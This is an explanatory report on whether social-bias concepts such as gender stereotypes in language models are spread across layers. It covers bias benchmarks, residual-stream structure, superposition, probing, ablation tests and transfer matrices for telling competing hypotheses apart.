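# Are social-bias concepts in language models distributed across layers, and how could one test it?

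## What are a social-bias concept, a feature and a layer?

Large language models are neural networks that predict text one word or word-piece at a time. They learn from very large amounts of human writing, including what people write about women and men, ethnic groups, and old and disabled people. From this they pick up ordinary knowledge, such as that Julia is usually a woman's name, but also stereotypes, so in the text they produce, a nurse tends to be "she" and an engineer "he". A model computes its prediction in a series of processing steps called layers, and the most closely studied models have between a dozen and a few dozen of them. The question is whether a stereotype depends on one layer or on several together, and what experiment could decide it. Most of the evidence comes from models that anyone can download, with at most about 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that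 training sets). These models are much smaller than the commercial systems most people use, so the findings may not apply to those systems.

### Three things that "bias" can mean

People call a model biased if it continues "The nurse said that" with "she" far more often than with "he". The word "biased" here covers three things that may not occur together.

A *social-bias concept* is either a demographic attribute or a stereotype association, both of which a model could represent internally. A *demographic attribute* is group membership as the model represents it, such as Julia being a woman's name or a grandfather being an old man. A *stereotype association* is a learned link between a group and a trait, role or judgement that the context does not support, such as a link between women and nursing when the sentence gives no clue about the nurse's gender. A *biased output* is a measurable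 difference in the model's text or decisions that follows the stereotype.

A single continuation shows very little, so a lean can be measured only by counting over many prompts or by using the model's own probabilities. For example, the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) includes a sample reply to the opening "I asked the nurse a question, and" that offers both "she answered kindly" and "he took the time to explain thoroughly".

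A hiring task shows how the three differ. Suppose a model compares two equally good applications for a management post, one from Julia and one from Ben. The model needs the demographic attribute to refer to Julia as "she", but it doesn't need a stereotype. It could identify the gender of every name on a long list without linking any of them to an occupation. Shan and Mueller (2025) built their tasks in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* around this difference. They had Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, label names by gender and race, and then label occupations the same way. Only the name task has right answers. With the label placed after the name, the model got gender right 87.3% of the time and race 94.9%. These figures measure how well the model recognises the attributes, so a model with no stereotypes could match them.

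Even if the model links men with running things and women with supporting roles, it may still recommend Julia and Ben at equal rates, perhaps because later training made it answer evenly whenever a question looks like a discrimination test. The size of the gap can depend on details of the prompt that are unrelated to the candidates. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested commercial and open models on résumé screening, with an instruction against bias in every prompt. They found almost no difference between groups when the prompts were simple. When they added a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%.

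Those differences favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. This is unequal treatment, but it does not follow the usual stereotype, so it is weak evidence of a stereotype association. Other hiring studies disagree about the direction of the gap, and *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the framing of the task and the gendered language of job descriptions may determine it. If removing a layer closes a hiring gap, that layer uses the demographic attribute, but a separate test is needed to show whether it also carries a stereotype.

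### The test sets

Researchers mostly measure stereotypes with a handful of public test sets.

- StereoSet pairs a context with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated continuation. By the count of D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, it has 2,106 items that fill a blank and 2,123 that add a whole sentence, on gender, profession, race and religion. The usual score is the share of items where the model gives the stereotypical version a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one.
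- BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA) describes a scene with two people and asks a question about them. In the ambiguous version the text does not contain the answer and the right choice is to decline. The disambiguated version adds a sentence that settles the matter.
- MBBQ puts parallel BBQ items into English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. It covers age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation.
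- SHADES collects stereotypes about many social groups in 16 languages, Turkish not among them.
- WinoBias consists of sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and tests whether a model attaches the pronoun to the occupation that the stereotype suggests. Some studies, Shan and Mueller's among them, borrow only its list of occupations.
- Bias in Bios is a collection of short real biographies with the person's occupation and gender. The task is to infer the occupation. As *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises the original result, representations of these biographies encode gender in ways that carry through to later inferences.

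In one MBBQ item, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the question is who was not comfortable using it. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) reports how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered. With no further evidence, the model chose the grandfather in English, Spanish and Dutch and declined to answer in Turkish. In Dutch, it still chose the grandfather after a sentence stating that the grandson was the one struggling. Because the same model gave a biased answer in one language and a correct answer in another for the same scene, no single score should be read as a property of the model.

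### Why outputs are not enough

A model can score well on such a test and still have the association. The best-known demonstration is *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025). They first gave GPT-4 the standard tests, and it did well, correctly choosing "not enough info" on 98% of ambiguous BBQ questions. They then adapted a method from psychology, giving the model a list of words such as "wedding" and "office" and telling it to write one of two names, say Julia or Ben, after each. The score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype of women, plus the share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype of men, minus one. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no association.

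Across eight models, the average score leaned in the stereotypical direction for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". Its decisions also leaned in the stereotypical direction. When GPT-4 had to divide a wedding workshop and a management workshop between Julia and Ben, it tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. Its answers were much more even when it was asked about one person at a time. It answered yes to women studying science 91% of the time and to women studying humanities 100% of the time.

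There are reasons to discount the size of these effects. The word test offers no neutral option, so a slight lean in the model's probabilities can push all sixteen assignments in the same direction. Bai and colleagues note that their decision task mirrors the word test, which may limit how far it predicts behaviour in ordinary use. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024. But the main point still holds, since it requires only that a model can appear unbiased in one kind of output and biased in another. Both tests measure only outputs. Finding where the association is located in the model, or how the model computes it, requires examining the model's internals.

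### From a sentence to output scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. GPT-2 Small, an early one from OpenAI, is a convenient example. According to D'Souza, it has 12 layers and uses a vector of 768 numbers for each piece of text.

The program first splits "The nurse said that" into tokens, here one per word. It looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a vector at each token position that every layer updates by adding its output. Before the first layer runs, the vector at "nurse" reflects only that word and its position, so the vector at "that" contains nothing about nurses.

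A *layer* is one attention block followed by one feed-forward block, or MLP. The attention block moves information between positions. Each of its 12 heads computes how much weight to give the current token and each earlier one, then copies a transformed part of their vectors to the current position. Information about the nurse can reach "that", where the model has to predict the next word, only through attention. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result back to 768. The architecture allows the step from "nurse" to "probably a woman" to happen in an MLP either at "nurse", before attention copies the result onward, or at "that", after attention has copied the occupation.

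Each block reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so the vector after layer $L$ is a plain sum:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding with its position, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in layer $\ell$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. What one layer writes stays in the stream until another layer deletes it, and the paper reports hints that some components do this.

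After the last layer the model rescales the vector and takes its dot product with one output vector $u$ per vocabulary token. The results are the output scores, or logits, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities. For the nurse sentence the interesting quantity is a difference:

$$\text{logit}(\text{she}) - \text{logit}(\text{he}) = (u_{\text{she}} - u_{\text{he}}) \cdot \text{norm}(x_{12})$$

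A difference of 2 makes "she" about seven times as probable as "he".

This sum makes it harder to locate a stereotype. The stream after layer 8 contains the embedding plus everything that layers 1 to 8 have added, so finding gender there does not show that layer 8 added it.

### Features and superposition

A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space, the space of the vectors that a network computes as it runs. A classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen", as if one direction represented gender. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an activation vector $x$ as a sum of features, $x = \sum_i f_i W_i$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is present.

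This is a hypothesis, and it does not always hold. For example, some models place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about such directions is well defined only when it specifies the model, the place in it, the definition of the feature and the dataset. In one of their examples, one research group defined gender as the difference between word pairs like "king" and "queen", while another studied gender bias in sentences like the one about asking a nurse a question. In this report's terms, the word pairs concern a demographic attribute and the nurse sentence comes closer to a stereotype association. Two papers could therefore report "gender" at different depths of the same model without contradicting each other.

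A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model presumably needs many more features than that. It could fit them in through *superposition*, which means giving each feature a direction that is almost perpendicular to the others. High-dimensional spaces contain enormous numbers of such directions. Because they are not exactly perpendicular, an active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but this interference is low as long as few features are active at once. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors showed this in a tiny network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the general condition as far fewer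 active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Because of superposition, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so we shouldn't expect to find one neuron dedicated to the concept "nurse". Superposition in this sense occurs within one layer's vector, and whether a feature can also spread over several layers is a separate question.

### Probes, ablations and sparse autoencoders

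A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. For example, one might collect the vectors after layer 8 for thousands of names and fit a logistic regression to separate women's names from men's. If it succeeds on new names, the vectors contain that information in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it.

*Ablation* means removing a component or a feature during a run to see what changes. To remove a feature with unit direction $d$, we replace $x$ with $x - (x \cdot d)\,d$ and let the run continue. If the gap between "she" and "he" then shrinks, something along that direction was contributing to it.

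A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites one layer's activations as a sum of a few *latents*, drawn from a dictionary of many thousands, each with its own direction. It learns the latents without labels, and researchers then look at which texts activate each one. The AI company Anthropic found a latent that responds to discussions of gender bias in professions. A latent is only a candidate for a feature, and one that responds to text about bias may play no part in making the model write "she" after "nurse". An ordinary SAE also covers only one layer. If a model carries one gender feature unchanged from layer 10 to layer 20, the SAEs at those two layers will each have a separate latent for it, with nothing to show that the two are the same.

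## What would it mean for a bias concept to be distributed across layers?

A researcher may find a gender feature at every layer from 10 to 20 even if only layer 10 computes it. Some people would call that feature distributed across layers and others would not. The claim that it is distributed can be tested only if we specify what the other ten layers contribute.

### Distributed over neurons or over layers

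In neural network research, a feature is usually called "distributed" if many neurons in one layer jointly represent it, as happens under superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of superposition. In the residual stream, superposition only stores features that the model has already computed, whereas among MLP neurons it is part of the computation, and the average neuron helps compute many features.

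Both versions concern a single layer. Suppose 200 of the 3,072 MLP neurons in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small together turn "nurse" into "probably a woman", and each of them also helps with dozens of unrelated features. That step is spread across many neurons but only one layer. A feature could also involve few neurons but several layers, such as one neuron in each of four layers adding a quarter of the feature. So we can't infer how many layers a stereotype involves from a failure to find a neuron dedicated to it.

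### Five hypotheses

There are at least five things that could be true of a feature and the layers around it.

- *Local feature*: one layer writes the feature, a layer shortly afterwards reads it, and no later layer uses it. It may stay in the stream unread, or a later layer may erase it.
- *Persistence*: one layer writes the feature and the residual stream carries it forward unchanged, so every later layer can read it.
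- *Joint computation*, also called cross-layer superposition: several layers each contribute part of the same feature, and none of them needs the other parts to compute its own.
- *Multi-step circuit*: one layer computes a feature, and a later layer reads it to compute a different feature.
- *Redundancy*: several layers can each supply the feature, so removing one of them changes little.

These forms of distribution can occur together. A model could compute "female name" jointly in its first three layers, carry it through later layers, and then use it as the first step of a circuit that ends in "nurse". A local feature almost has to belong to a multi-step circuit, because it can affect the output only through what later layers write after reading it.

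The literature does not always distinguish between the five. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) uses "global" both for features that several layers build and for features that merely persist across layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) takes cross-layer superposition to mean a few features, active at the same time in several layers, that encode a single meaningful concept. This definition is looser than the one used here, since a chain from "female name" to "nurse" might satisfy it if we count the stereotype as one concept. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) does distinguish persistence from joint formation.

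### Why "readable at many layers" is a weak claim

Let $v$ be the direction of a gender feature. Since the residual stream is a running sum, any $v$ that a layer adds stays there unless a later layer writes $-v$. A probe that detects gender at layer 3 will therefore usually also detect it at layers 4, 5 and 6, unless later writes erase or obscure the feature. For a name like Julia, the probe may even succeed before layer 1, since the embedding already distinguishes the name from others.

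So probes could read gender accurately at all twelve layers even if only one layer had computed it, or none had. Similar vectors at neighbouring layers are no better as evidence that several layers contributed, because most of each vector was already in the residual stream. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) makes a related point about seven open models of up to 7 billion parameters, which is that high similarity between two layers does not necessarily mean they repeat the same computation. The claim that layers compute gender jointly or redundantly is much stronger than the claim that gender can be read at each layer, because it requires several layers to have learned something about gender.

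### A toy example with four layers

In a toy model with four layers, suppose the output depends only on how much of the direction $v$ the stream contains after layer 4. In the intact model that amount is 1, which represents the whole preference for "she" over "he" after "The nurse said that".

Under persistence, the layers write $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ and the running total is $(0, 1, 1, 1)$. Deleting layer 2's write makes the total zero at every layer, and deleting any other layer's write doesn't change it. If the feature is local, layer 3 might use it and then erase it, giving writes of $(0, 1, -1, 0)$ and a total of $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. The output then depends on what layer 3 wrote in some other direction. If layer 3 instead leaves $v$ in place, the total is the same as under persistence, but removing $v$ from the stream after layer 3 doesn't affect the output.

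Under joint computation, the layers write $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$ and the total rises through $(0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1)$. Deleting any one write lowers the total by 0.25 and deleting any two lowers it by 0.5, so the effects are additive. A probe might not show the rise at all, because a quarter of the feature may be enough to distinguish women from men.

In a multi-step circuit, layer 1 writes a direction $u$ at right angles to $v$. Layer 3 reads $u$ and writes $v$, so the total for $v$ is $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. Deleting either write, or both, removes all of $v$. Adding the losses from the two separate deletions would therefore give 2, although the final total for $v$ is only 1.

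Now suppose the model is redundant, in that layer 3 writes $v$ only if layer 2 has not. In the intact model the writes are $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ and the total is $(0, 1, 1, 1)$, as under persistence. If we delete layer 2's write, layer 3 writes $v$ instead, so the total becomes $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ and the output does not change. Deleting only layer 3's write also has no effect, but deleting both reduces the total to $(0, 0, 0, 0)$.

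These cases differ in how the joint loss compares with the sum of the separate losses. The joint loss equals the sum for joint computation, is smaller for a multi-step circuit, and is larger for redundancy. The comparison has to use logits because softmax would distort the additive case. Even with logits it is approximate, because the model rescales the final vector and a deletion can change the scale.

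The effect of deleting layers separately also has to be compared with the effect of deleting them together one prompt at a time. Suppose that layer 1 writes the gender feature for names and layer 3 writes it for occupations. In a test set with equal numbers of name prompts and occupation prompts, deleting either layer would remove half the effect on average, and deleting both would remove all of it. This looks like joint computation, although only one layer wrote the feature in each prompt.

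### Do trained models show these patterns?

Studies of trained models provide evidence for all three deletion patterns, but none of it comes from tests of stereotypes. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the connections inside a model as logic gates. An ADDER gate sums its inputs, an OR gate works as long as one input remains, and an AND gate needs all of them. These gates correspond to the deletion patterns for joint computation, redundancy and a multi-step circuit, respectively.

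They looked for such gates in GPT-2 Small on a name-completion task. Given a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". They removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the output probabilities changed. At ADDER gates, removing two connections had a significantly larger effect than removing one. At AND gates, the two effects were similar, and at OR gates, removing one connection had little effect.

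This confirms less than it seems, because Chen and colleagues had used a similar intervention to sort the connections into gates. The gates also correspond only loosely to the five hypotheses. An AND gate takes two inputs in parallel, whereas the steps of a circuit run in sequence, and one cannot distinguish the two by deletions alone. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output and tended to combine shallow with deep layers, but an ADDER gate can equally sum two different features.

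The best evidence for redundancy comes from the same task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that three attention heads in GPT-2 Small help the model predict the correct name. The correct name's logit exceeds the competing name's by 2.57, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. Several heads can belong to one layer, so this is redundancy between heads, not necessarily between layers.

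Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements on the intact model can miss a backup. They construct a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, gradient and effect when deleted alone. Layers 3 and 4 of the redundant toy model are such a pair, since both write nothing and deleting either one changes nothing. Deleting one layer at a time will therefore miss layer 3, and it may make layer 2 look unimportant as well.

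In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that whole layers can compensate for damage to earlier ones. They compared a layer's direct effect, which is the change in the output if every other component keeps its original value, with its total effect, which includes the responses of later layers. In the redundant toy model, layer 2 has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0. In the multi-step circuit, layer 1 has no direct effect on $v$ and a total effect of 1. When a model with 7 billion parameters completed factual statements, the direct effect was larger than the total effect for most layers and prompts, although one would expect the reverse because damage should spread. For the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

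However, part of that recovery came from something other than redundancy. Some late MLPs normally push down the most likely token, and they pushed less once the attention layer that promoted it was gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair generally works this way. They say that a later component always opposes the signal in proportion to its strength, and a deletion merely reduces that opposition.

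In the toy model, layer 2 would write 1 and layer 3 would subtract 0.8 times the amount of $v$ it reads, leaving 0.2. Deleting layer 2 lowers the total by only 0.2, as if something had replaced most of its contribution, although no other layer can supply the feature. The joint test fails too, because deleting layer 3 alone raises the total by 0.8. The separate losses therefore sum to $-0.6$, and the joint loss of 0.2 is larger than that, as it would be under redundancy. Only deleting layer 3 alone distinguishes the two cases, since this strengthens the feature if the layer is a counterweight and does nothing if it is a dormant backup.

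To distinguish the two in real models, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal's strength in steps instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on should give a flat line followed by a jump, and a counterweight should give a sloping line. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on a true-or-false task, 68 of the 81 downstream units they tested responded reliably along a line, and 52 of those were counterweights. They had selected units that write words for truth or falsity, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. A straight line also doesn't rule out redundancy altogether, because a layer that tops up the feature by exactly the missing amount would produce one too. Still, a small effect from a single deletion is weak evidence of redundancy until someone has checked for counterweights.

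### The case for joint computation

It may seem odd for a model to split one feature over several layers when they run one after another. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, explain why it could be natural. Write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the updates of two successive layers and $h$ for the stream before them. The stream afterwards is

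$$h + g_1(h) + g_2(h + g_1(h))$$

The second layer reads both $h$ and what the first layer added to it. If it doesn't use the addition, the last term is $g_2(h)$, and the two layers behave like two halves of one wide layer. Lindsey and colleagues describe successive layers as "almost parallel branches", with an extra connection from the earlier layer to the later.

Suppose that recognising a woman's name takes one step. A model with 12 layers has far more depth than the task needs, so it could split the task between layers. Layers 1 and 2 could each read the name from the residual stream and add part of the representation of "female". The model could then use the neurons of both layers for the same task, just as superposition within a layer lets it share neurons between features. It is unclear how much a model would gain from this. The survey on feature superposition found no published bound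 on how many features a network can hold across layers.

The argument establishes that joint computation is possible, and it depends on the second layer ignoring what the first one wrote. Kim and Lim measured how far this holds for neighbouring layers. Their quantity is the change that the first layer causes in the second layer's update:

$$\delta = g_2(h + g_1(h)) - g_2(h)$$

This interaction is zero if the layers work in parallel. In fully trained models it averaged 0.52 to 0.80 times the size of the second layer's update, compared with 0.30 to 0.43 at the earliest checkpoint. (Kim and Lim call it "joint computation", which is almost the opposite of what the term means here.) Neighbouring layers are therefore far from parallel overall. But these are averages over entire updates on ordinary text, and two layers that interact in many ways could still compute a particular feature in parallel.

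Lindsey and colleagues also looked for the pattern in an 18-layer model, using a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers several layers at once. Many features grew and faded gradually over the layers, as joint computation would predict. But they point out that this could also happen if one layer produces a feature and the next amplifies it. In the toy model, layer 1 could write 0.25, and layers 2, 3 and 4 could then add all, half and a third of the $v$ they read. The totals are again $(0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1)$, but deleting layer 1 now removes everything, because the other layers have nothing to amplify, and deleting layer 2 removes half. Only a deletion can distinguish amplification from joint computation. A dictionary's weights are a poor substitute, since Demou and colleagues found that crosscoder latents with weights spread over eight layers depended on only about two of them.

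### Is "female name" to "nurse" one feature or two?

We can also tell joint computation from a multi-step circuit by comparing the directions that the layers write. Two layers that contribute to the same feature should write in the same direction. If the earlier layer writes in a direction nearly perpendicular to the later layer's, and the later layer depends on the earlier layer's output, then the earlier layer is writing an intermediate feature in a different subspace.

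A model completing "Julia works at the hospital as a" might prefer "nurse" to "doctor", but not if the name were Ben. An early layer could write a direction $u$ for "female name", which attention then copies to the last word. From there, the model could reach "nurse" in at least two ways. A later layer could combine $u$ with information about the hospital and write a new direction $v$ that favours "nurse". Or $u$ itself could overlap with the output vector for "nurse", so that carrying $u$ forward favours "nurse" without a second step.

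We can tell whether there is one feature or two by removing $u$ from the stream just after the later layer has run. If the preference for "nurse" remains, the model had already converted gender into occupation, and there are two features. If it disappears, the output depended directly on $u$, and there is only one. Two features should also activate on different inputs. "Julia works at a bank" should activate "female name" but not "nurse", and a sentence about Ben checking a patient's drip could activate "nurse" but not "female name".

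If "female name" and "nurse" are two separate features, neither is a stereotype. The first is a correct demographic attribute, and the second is a reasonable word to expect in a hospital. The stereotype association is the link between them, which consists of the weights the later layer uses to read one and write the other. Someone searching for a single "women are nurses" feature could fail to find one in a model that has the association. The association would involve more than one layer as a multi-step circuit, which is not evidence that the layers compute it jointly.

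The answer could differ in the other direction, from "The nurse said that" to "she". If a later layer responds to "nurse" by writing the same direction $u$ that Julia's name produces, the model has one gender feature that both words activate, though only the name justifies it. Deleting $u$ would then remove the correct pronoun for Julia along with the stereotyped one for the nurse.

The subspace criterion has two weaknesses. First, it is a matter of degree. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04 or less, so unrelated features are normally nearly perpendicular. Related features may fall anywhere between perpendicular and parallel, and a cosine of 0.4 doesn't establish whether they count as one feature or two. Second, a feature can change direction without changing its meaning. Lindsey and colleagues found that many features drift substantially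 from layer to layer, and that MLPs seem to pass many of them on unmodified but along a different axis. The criterion would count a rotated copy of "female name" as a second feature, although the model has computed nothing new.

The activating inputs also help distinguish a copy of a feature from a new feature, because only a copy is active on the same inputs as the original. This works well for "female name" and "nurse", which often occur without each other. It works badly for "female name" and "expect the pronoun she", which nearly always occur together in ordinary text, so a researcher would have to write prompts in which only one of them occurs.

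The table gives the predictions for a single prompt, measured on logits and assuming no counterweights.

| Hypothesis | Probes at successive layers | Deleting one layer's write | Deleting two layers' writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local feature | Readable from the layer that writes it; unreadable later only if another layer erases it | Deleting the write removes whatever depends on it; removing the feature from the stream further on does nothing | Writer and reader: no more than either alone |
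| Persistence | Readable from one layer onwards | Everything for the layer that writes it, nothing for the others | The sum of the separate losses |
| Joint computation | Gradual rise, unless a fraction of the feature is enough for the probe | Each layer's share | The sum of the shares |
| Multi-step circuit | The intermediate feature becomes readable first and the final one later | Everything, from either layer | No more than either alone |
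| Redundancy | Same as persistence if the backup is dormant | Little or nothing | Everything, if no third layer can supply the feature |

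## What can probes show about where bias information sits?

Before deleting a layer's contribution to a feature, a researcher has to know how the residual stream represents that feature. Researchers usually learn this by training probes, which take little compute and work at every layer.

### Training a probe at every layer

To compare layers, we write a few thousand sentences such as "Julia works at a bank" and "Ben works at a bank", label each with the gender of the name, and save the residual stream after every layer, either at one chosen token or averaged over the sentence. The logistic regression for each layer learns a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

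$$P(\text{woman} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

is high for women's names and low for men's. Finally, we test each probe on sentences that we kept out of training. Plotting the scores layer by layer shows how decodability changes with depth.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) reports probe accuracy by layer for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. The texts varied in style, which was associated with either women or men, and in the gender of the name they were signed with. Probes identified the style with 96.2% accuracy at layer 1 and 98.8% at layer 5. For the gender of the name, accuracy peaked at 71.7%, also at layer 5, and stayed between 61% and 68% at most later layers. The probes read an average over all tokens, and a name takes up only a few of them, while style affects the whole text. The lower accuracy for names therefore need not mean that the model represents their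 gender poorly.

The choice of test sentences can change the score even more. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) tested six open models on four kinds of bias. They measured the AUC, the probability that a random text from one group scores higher than a random text from the other, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was about 1.0 when every sentence contained an explicit marker such as "he" or "she", but 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text.

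Only the share of sentences containing a marker had changed; the models were the same. If 30% of texts contain a marker, then in 49% of comparisons neither text does, and the probe can do no better than chance. Even a perfect probe would then score only $1 - 0.49/2 \approx 0.76$. A score near 0.5 on a small sample may just mean the test was too weak, and Hai and Li recommend reporting it as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

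A probe trained on names detects a demographic attribute such as gender, so even a perfect score is not evidence of a stereotype. To test for a stereotype association, we could apply the same probe to text that doesn't indicate anyone's gender. If it classifies "The nurse said that" as female and "The engineer said that" as male, the activations encode a gender that the sentence doesn't support.

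### Has the probe memorised the names?

A linear probe on vectors of 3,072 numbers can typically fit any labelling of 3,000 names, including a random one. A high score may therefore reflect what the probe learned in training rather than how the model organises names.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorise labels. They gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising. Its *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. When they tested probes for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored about the same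 on the real task (97.3%) but 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points, compared with 26 for the linear probe.

The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer. The same could happen with a gender probe, since the early layers of a transformer are close to the embedding, where each name has its own vector.

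Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the answers. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, because the best solution is pure memorisation. A more direct remedy for names is to let no name appear in both the training and the test set. Memorising names then does not help on the test set, and accuracy on a random-label control falls to chance by construction. The same rule should apply to occupations and sentence templates. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) goes further and uses no first names in the fit. It derives a gender direction from pairs of gendered words, leaving out "Mary" and "John".

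Splitting by name does not help if women's names occur more often in sentences about hospitals, because the probe could predict gender from the hospital context. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in probes for reasoning steps, which could use a step's position as a shortcut. One of its controls shuffled the real labels among steps at the same position. For gender, we could shuffle the labels among biographies of people with the same occupation. A probe trained on these shuffled labels can beat chance only by using information about occupation, so its score shows how much of the original result occupation might explain.

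Another weakness of accuracy is that it may be close to 100% at every layer. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a finer measure based on how much data a probe needs. For gender, we would count the bits needed to send someone the gender labels of a set of texts whose activations they already have. The first batch takes one bit per label. We then train a probe on that batch and use its predictions to encode the next one, where a label that the probe gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. We retrain after each batch until we have sent all the labels. *Compression* is the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the number needed with one. A compression of 20 means that a label takes 0.05 bits on average, which is possible only if the probe did well after very few examples.

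### Testing a probe at a different layer

Probes at two layers can be equally accurate but rely on different directions. To check whether they do, we train a probe at layer $i$ and test it, unchanged, at layer $j$. Doing this for all pairs gives a *transfer matrix*, with one row per training layer and one column per test layer.

The table shows the first row of this matrix for three made-up four-layer models. In each model, women's and men's names lie one unit to either side of a midpoint along some direction, with random variation of standard deviation 0.5.

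| Gender direction | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same at every layer | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Turns by 30° at each layer | 98% | 96% | 84% | 50% |
| Layers 3 and 4 use an unrelated direction | 98% | 98% | 50% | 50% |

If the direction is stable across layers, scores are high throughout the matrix. If it drifts, scores are high on the diagonal and fall with distance from it. Two unrelated directions produce two square blocks of high scores, with chance performance elsewhere.

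The 84% in the second row comes from a direction that has already turned by 60°. A probe responds only to the part of an activation that lies along its own $w$, so it can keep working while the representation rotates. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) makes this point about probes moved between models. A test should therefore compare the probes' directions as well. *CogBias* (2026), which studies cognitive rather than social biases, reports cosines above 0.7 between probes at adjacent layers in the middle of the model and below 0.3 between distant ones, which looks like drift. But probe directions also vary with the training sample, so the benchmark should be the cosine between two probes trained at the same layer on different halves of the data. The average activation also shifts from layer to layer, so a probe can fail merely because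 its threshold is wrong. Using the AUC avoids this because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

We can't infer from a stable direction how many layers contributed to it. Persistence, joint computation and redundancy would all produce a uniformly high matrix, because in all three every write goes in the same direction. Good transfer doesn't rule out a second direction either. If layer 3 adds a new gender direction and leaves the old one in the stream, the probe from layer 1 still scores 98% at layer 4. The blocks appear only if something has erased or masked the earlier direction.

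### What probes have found

The most detailed layer-by-layer evidence on gender comes from encoders, models that process a whole text at once instead of predicting the next word. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used the 396,347 biographies in Bias in Bios to measure compression at each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and JINA models, and of the same architectures with random weights. (Their printed formula has the ratio inverted, but their values only make sense as defined above.) In the trained models, compression fell over the earlier layers, eventually below the level of the random models, and then rose to its highest value at the last layer (23.08 in BERT-large).

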